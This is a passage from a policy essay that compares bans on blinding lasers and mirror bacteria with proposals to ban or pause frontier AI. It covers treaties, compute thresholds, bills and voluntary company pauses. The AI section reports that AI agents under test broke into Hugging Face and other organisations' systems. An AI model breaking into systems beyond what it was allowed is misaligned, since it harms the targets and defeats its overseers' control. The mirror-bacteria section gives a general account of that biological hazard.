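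Nobody has confirmed that an army has used a banned blinding laser weapon since 1995. Without inspections, this is weak evidence that armies have none in storage. It is better evidence that they haven't used them, because doctors would notice if many soldiers came back from a war with burnt retinas.

### Whether the weapon was worth having

Sceptics say, with a good deal of truth, that states gave up only a weapon of little value. The American delegation's wording became the core of the ban, and the United States kept the lasers it relied on for targeting. It also stood to gain from the ban, because an army with many pilots and gunners has more to lose than most from a cheap weapon that blinds them. The Pentagon described cancelling its own system partly as a chance to stop the weapon from spreading.

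But some still saw value in the weapon. The US Army had wanted a full production contract that summer, and Norinco evidently expected to find customers. Nobody can say how useful armies would have found blinding lasers after ten years of training with them.

Governments had called the same conference to strengthen the rules on landmines, which had maimed large numbers of civilians and concerned the public far more than lasers did. Yet the talks on mines broke down in Vienna, while the delegates settled the laser ban in four half-day sessions. Many armies already owned mines and had plans that depended on them, whereas hardly any had a laser weapon to give up. The comparison supports the sceptics' view that states gave up little by accepting the ban. It also suggests that this was partly because the ban came early, and that the same ban might have failed a decade later.

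### Mirror molecules and mirror cells

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Chemists can make the opposite forms. These mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes do not fit them and so break them down slowly.

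A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse every molecule in an existing bacterium at once. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible routes. Scientists might learn to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts and then repeat the process with mirror parts, or they might convert a living bacterium step by step.

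Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but it recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in people, other animals and plants.

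A mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might also protect it outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have trouble feeding on most sugars and amino acids because they have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on these alone. Adamala and her colleagues could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

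The standard precautions of the 1970s would offer limited protection against mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on an artificial nutrient, much as NIH required weakened hosts for recombinant DNA. But bacteria can evolve to lose that dependence, and once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer an unsafe one. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat a whole ecosystem with them.

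### The warning and the response to it

The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with 38 authors and a 299-page technical report. Most of the group initially doubted that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell before giving it up, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Like Paul Berg in 1971, these scientists argued against their own research plans, which makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for the warning.

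They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the mirror building blocks of DNA and RNA. They did not ask for new limits on other research with mirror molecules.

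The 38 authors thought that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that spending $500 million to $1 billion on the problem might shorten the wait. David Relman was also one of the 38.

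Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. That February, participants at the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where scientists discussed which experiments should be off limits. A meeting in Singapore, originally planned for early 2026, took place on 28 September, according to the news site KZ24.

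UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. Cuéllar and his co-authors asked funders to promise not to pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria, but UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told The Biologist he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium.

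The clearest official commitment so far is the footnote on mirror organisms in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, but the footnote mentions only whole organisms. A laboratory that made a mirror genome with no stated plan to put it in a cell might still qualify for a grant, which Adamala and her colleagues wanted to prevent. The policy also does not bind privately funded researchers.

Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) sets out a strategy for the United States to prevent anyone in the world from creating it. RAND's researchers argue that waiting for the technology to develop and then managing its harms cannot work, because containment may be impossible once a single mirror organism exists. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they want the United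 States to work openly with China, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke a competition.

### Doubts about a ban

Some scientists think it is too early for a ban, partly because the danger may be overstated. British government advisers point out that the same reversed structure that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system could make it worse at infecting cells. Many disease bacteria depend on proteins that bind to particular molecules in their host, and mirror versions of these proteins would not fit. Adamala and her colleagues reply that a bacterium may not need such proteins if nothing kills it once it gets in. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has seen a mirror bacterium in an animal.

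In the 1970s Rowe and Martin could test the fears about recombinant DNA by feeding modified bacteria to mice. The equivalent experiment with mirror bacteria would require someone to create the organism that the ban is supposed to prevent. Researchers can still expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which the *Science* paper encourages. Reassuring results would weaken the case for a ban, but they could hardly prove that a whole organism was safe. A moratorium that lasts until someone proves safety could therefore easily become permanent.

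A ban would also give up possible benefits, since mirror bacteria could plausibly manufacture mirror drugs and perhaps serve as living treatments themselves. "Confronting risks of mirror life" accepts this but says that chemists can make the molecules in other ways. That is a good answer for small molecules, but less convincing for large proteins, which are laborious to synthesise, and for uses nobody has thought of yet. Even so, a somewhat cheaper way to make certain drugs would not justify a small chance of the worst case.

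The most practical objection is that useful and dangerous research overlap. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins. A mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell, as RBC-Ukraine notes. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict. Biologists know best where a limit would do the least damage, but Cuéllar and his co-authors warn that some biologists may want to protect their own projects.

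### Acting before interests form

Cuéllar and his two co-authors contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. The United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. By then one country had the bomb, and others did not want to give up the option of building it. In October 2025, Cuéllar and his co-authors knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, though some laboratories had stated it as a goal. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and a state that used them as a weapon could not protect its own people or crops.

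For now, a ban would deprive a small number of scientists of little more than a long-term ambition. Wain-Hobson, who welcomed the American footnote, complains that Europeans have seriously discussed mirror life while saying little about gain-of-function research, whose risks go back 20 years. Unlike gain-of-function research, mirror-cell research has very few laboratories, grants or careers behind it, but that could change if a company found a profitable use for a mirror ribosome.

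## Proposals to ban or pause frontier AI, and what the precedents are said to show

By late 2026, frontier AI had already done harm, so it was too late for a ban to prevent all of it. In July, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its system had also got into four other online services.

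Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, and Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company. All these break-ins happened during tests, and the known damage was to computer systems rather than people. Families have also sued AI companies over suicides they blame on chatbots, though the companies deny responsibility.

The dispute is now about whether to ban frontier AI before a catastrophe. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act at once instead of "waiting for another warning shot". The break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose control of AI agents during tests. In that respect they are better grounds for a pause than the 2014 laboratory accidents, none of which involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they are much weaker evidence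 that a future system would kill everyone, which is what most supporters of a ban fear.

### Proposals to stop or slow development

Tens of thousands of people have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be a moratorium, lasting until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Nobody has specified how to tell when scientists agree.

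A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

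To enforce this, the coalition would locate the specialised chips that AI companies use and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. The limit would therefore not hinder small projects but would make a secret large one very slow.

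The coalition would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing. Scher and his colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They admit the political will for it does not yet exist.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did so. Several employees of leading AI companies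 endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill then, because unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress.

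Many people inside the industry want to slow down without stopping. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

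Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He was worried partly by the attack on Hugging Face and partly by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In November he followed this with an outline for a law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises:

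- companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally;
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee;
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one;
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

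This is closer to licensing reactors than to a ban. Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and that only a ban would do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. The two camps disagree mainly about whether it can. If so, a licence makes sense, but if nobody can make frontier AI safe, a licence would only delay the disaster.

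On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives no figure for the first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the company also does not say who would check compliance. OpenAI wants the companies to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants a law.

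### Rules already in force

Governments have adopted much milder rules than a ban or pause. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be, although the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a dangerous one.

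| Rule or proposal | Operations used in training | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| The same treaty | More than 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ or more | Pause until federal rules exist | Bill |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Testing and incident reports | In force |
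| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans | In force |

The US government relies on companies' cooperation. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

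Some companies have gone further on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Like the Berg letter, these pauses cannot be enforced, but they are shorter, and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its competitors are equally careful. The Harvard biologists had the same problem when they followed the NIH Guidelines while their Californian rivals raced ahead.

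### What each side takes from history

Scher and his colleagues argue that accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", because nuclear regulators require strict precautions against reactor accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison of scale is fair, since the worst case in the 1957 Brookhaven study was 3,400 deaths and about 8 billion people are alive today.

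The figure of 10 per cent is much less secure because it comes from opinion, including a 2023 survey of respondents at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything, while most gave a lower figure. In the 1950s, experts' estimates of the chance of a reactor accident differed by a factor of 10,000, and there is no reason to expect experts to agree more closely about AI that has not been built.

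Their argument would still hold if the probability of catastrophe were much lower, but not if it were arbitrarily low. A one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But delay would also lead to deaths if AI would speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year without it would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. At a probability of one in 10,000, a two-year ban would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the risk completely, counting only people now alive. At 10 per cent, the ban would have to last more than a thousand years to do so. People who disagree about a ban mostly disagree about this probability, which cannot be estimated from the historical cases.

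Nuclear power is also a precedent for licensing more than for prohibition, because most countries that feared accidents built reactors anyway. Scher and his colleagues accept that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but argue that their proposed ban is justified because superintelligence is unlike anything else. This position is consistent, but it limits how much precedents can support it.

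In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the view that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that any lead gained by deregulating will not last, and his best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. That claim is too strong, since cheaper batteries and subsidies also contributed a lot, and the standards were a response to pollution that people could already measure. Even if he is right, his examples support well-designed regulation and do little to support a ban.

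Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin (2019) argue against early rules in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies. They say that most innovations do more good than harm, and that governments should generally deal with problems as they appear. This approach works for harms that a society can notice and correct, such as a biased hiring program, but not for a mistake that nobody survives. Relying on it for frontier AI therefore means assuming that AI won't cause such a mistake, which is what the two sides disagree about.

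In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that stopping AI need not require a police state or the end of economic growth. Bans and crushing regulations have stopped progress in particular industries while the rest of society carried on. Anyone who complains that overregulation ruined nuclear power has to accept part of this argument, because that complaint implies that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades.

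### Defining superintelligence

A ban needs a definition that an inspector can apply, and the definitions of superintelligence are loose. The Los Angeles Times describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A summary quoted by MeriTalk also includes systems that match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some models on sale in 2026 already fit the summary's description. Courts would want a much more exact definition when a 20-year sentence is at stake.

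Developers usually also have to build an AI system before anyone can test it for a dangerous ability. The same difficulty arises with mirror bacteria, but biologists can tell whether a cell is made of mirror molecules, while nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

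Many of the proposals use the number of operations in training because it is easier to verify, an advantage it shares with the steel exemplar in the 1988 law on plastic guns. But it measures the computing that went into a model rather than what the model can do, and Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The right threshold also falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in three years and will no longer exceed the limit in the draft treaty. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

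### Chips and files

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One of his main findings is that governments control physical things much more successfully than information. He thinks an international system like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI if AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks the norms and guidelines used for genetic engineering would be a better model.

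Encryption is his cautionary example. In the 1970s American academics invented a practical way for strangers to exchange secret messages, and the National Security Agency feared it would no longer be able to read foreign communications. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, while American software companies lost sales. Some products included deliberately weakened encryption to satisfy the rules, which left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023, long after the government had dismantled most of the controls.

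Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a great deal of electricity, so a government could find and inspect them, as it can with uranium. The trained model, however, is a file, like encryption software. Anyone with a copy of a published model can run it on far fewer chips, and no government can recall every copy, as the State Department learned with the design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol. A ban is therefore much easier to enforce against models that nobody has trained yet, which is a reason for a government to act early if it is going to act at all.

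Chips are still a less convenient means of control than reactor fuel. The treaty would forbid training a new model but allow running an old one, and a company can use the same chips for both. Inspectors would therefore need continuous access to the machines until someone develops a tamper-resistant way to tell the two uses apart.

The limits on research would be even harder to enforce. MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. But scientists who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos disapproved and told nobody in authority. Good legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers might lead more people to report what they know.

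### Private money

The United States has controlled recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research mainly through conditions on grants. Such conditions would work badly for frontier AI because private investors fund most of it. A government could refuse to buy models from a company that broke the rules, but this would hardly threaten a company with millions of other customers. An effective American ban would need a statute, and Congress failed to pass one for recombinant DNA even when the biotechnology industry hardly existed.

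The companies also have far more to lose than the biologists did. In September 2026 Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation in what would be the largest stock market flotation in history, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Blinding lasers and edited babies had few or no customers when governments banned them, so these bans are weak evidence about whether a government can stop something that hundreds of millions of people use.

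Austria is the main counterexample, since its voters rejected a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, but that reactor had never supplied electricity. A ban on superintelligence might likewise be easier than a ban on existing AI, because nobody depends on superintelligence yet. But investors have already funded the attempt to build it, which makes a ban harder.

### Rival states

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His company profits from continued development, but the worry is not only commercial. Scher and his colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Abiri's evidence that the gap is shrinking also supports the worry, because a lead too short to justify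 giving up safety rules is also too short for one country to pause for long.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is weaker evidence that rivals can cooperate than it first appears. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, and Vermeer records that their delegation joined the consensus. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that the government had by then secretly begun to use the new genetics in such weapons, although it had promised in 1972 to give them up. Western scientists kept to the agreement with no way to check whether the Soviet military was doing the same. Supporters of an AI treaty are therefore right to emphasise verification so heavily.

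Supporters of a ban or pause can take a little more encouragement from efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer writes that only ten have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which gave it up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped to achieve this, but it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas under an AI treaty the two leading countries would also have to stop developing frontier AI.

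Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is just about possible. But compliance would be harder to verify, because satellites that let each side count the other's missile silos can't detect a research programme running inside an ordinary data centre.

Whether governments would keep to a ban on superintelligence depends largely on whether they believe its owner could control it. Mirror bacteria would endanger the country that made them, so no country gains by making them first. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believed that nobody could control superintelligence, they would have a similar reason to stop, and cheating would be pointless. If they believe that whoever builds it first will control it, they have the same kind of incentive to build it as the powers that wanted the bomb in 1946. Neither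 government has publicly accepted that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

### Free speech

American law adds an obstacle that most other countries do not have. First Amendment lawsuits helped end the controls on encryption, and the appeals court that dismissed the challenge to New Jersey's gun-file law left unclear how much computer code counts as speech. A limit on the number of chips a company may use for training should be fairly safe from such challenges, because it does not stop anyone from saying or publishing anything.

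A ban on research into better algorithms is much more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially if it covers papers and conversations between scientists. In an earlier attempt to suppress dangerous knowledge, the US government persuaded a federal judge in 1979 to bar The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

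### Evidence beyond the famous cases

All of these arguments rely on hand-picked cases. Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, listed many restricted or abandoned technologies in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, including human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccine research. Her list disproves the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds because she was looking for examples of it.

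An invented example shows how picking cases misleads both sides. Suppose scientists issue warnings about 200 technologies, 20 of which are dangerous. Governments restrict 30 of the 200, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless. The 10 dangerous ones they leave alone cause disasters. Someone who studies the disasters will find 10 correct warnings that were ignored and conclude that governments should listen, while someone who studies the needless restrictions will find 20 false alarms and conclude that they should not. Hardly anyone will write about the 160 harmless technologies that governments rightly left alone, but without counting them one cannot see that only one warning in ten is correct.

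Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner came closer than most to a proper count of regulatory false alarms. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, which built on an earlier study, they examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had cited as examples. They found only four in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out to be unreal: the swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still uncertain, or governments had not regulated it.

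This is a good reason to distrust lists of regulatory mistakes, but it does not mean that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, not a sample of all rules. The method also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a doubtful case may stay in the uncertain group indefinitely. A rule against a real but tiny risk does not count as an error, however much it costs. The four confirmed cases are also weak evidence about banning a technology, since two of them concerned natural diseases.

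People who believe that serious regulation needs a disaster often cite the American drug law of 1938. In autumn 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, argue that the disaster did not produce the law by itself. Reformers had been pushing a bill since 1933, and officials at the Food and Drug Administration worked to present the deaths as a failure of the existing law.

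A single law cannot establish a rule about disasters, and this one gives some support to both sides. The bill had been stuck for years until people died, as pessimists about early regulation would expect. But Congress could then act within months because reformers had already done most of the drafting. Scher and his colleagues likewise want a treaty ready for governments to adopt if an emergency changes their minds. Their plan would still fail if the first emergency were the one the treaty is meant to prevent.
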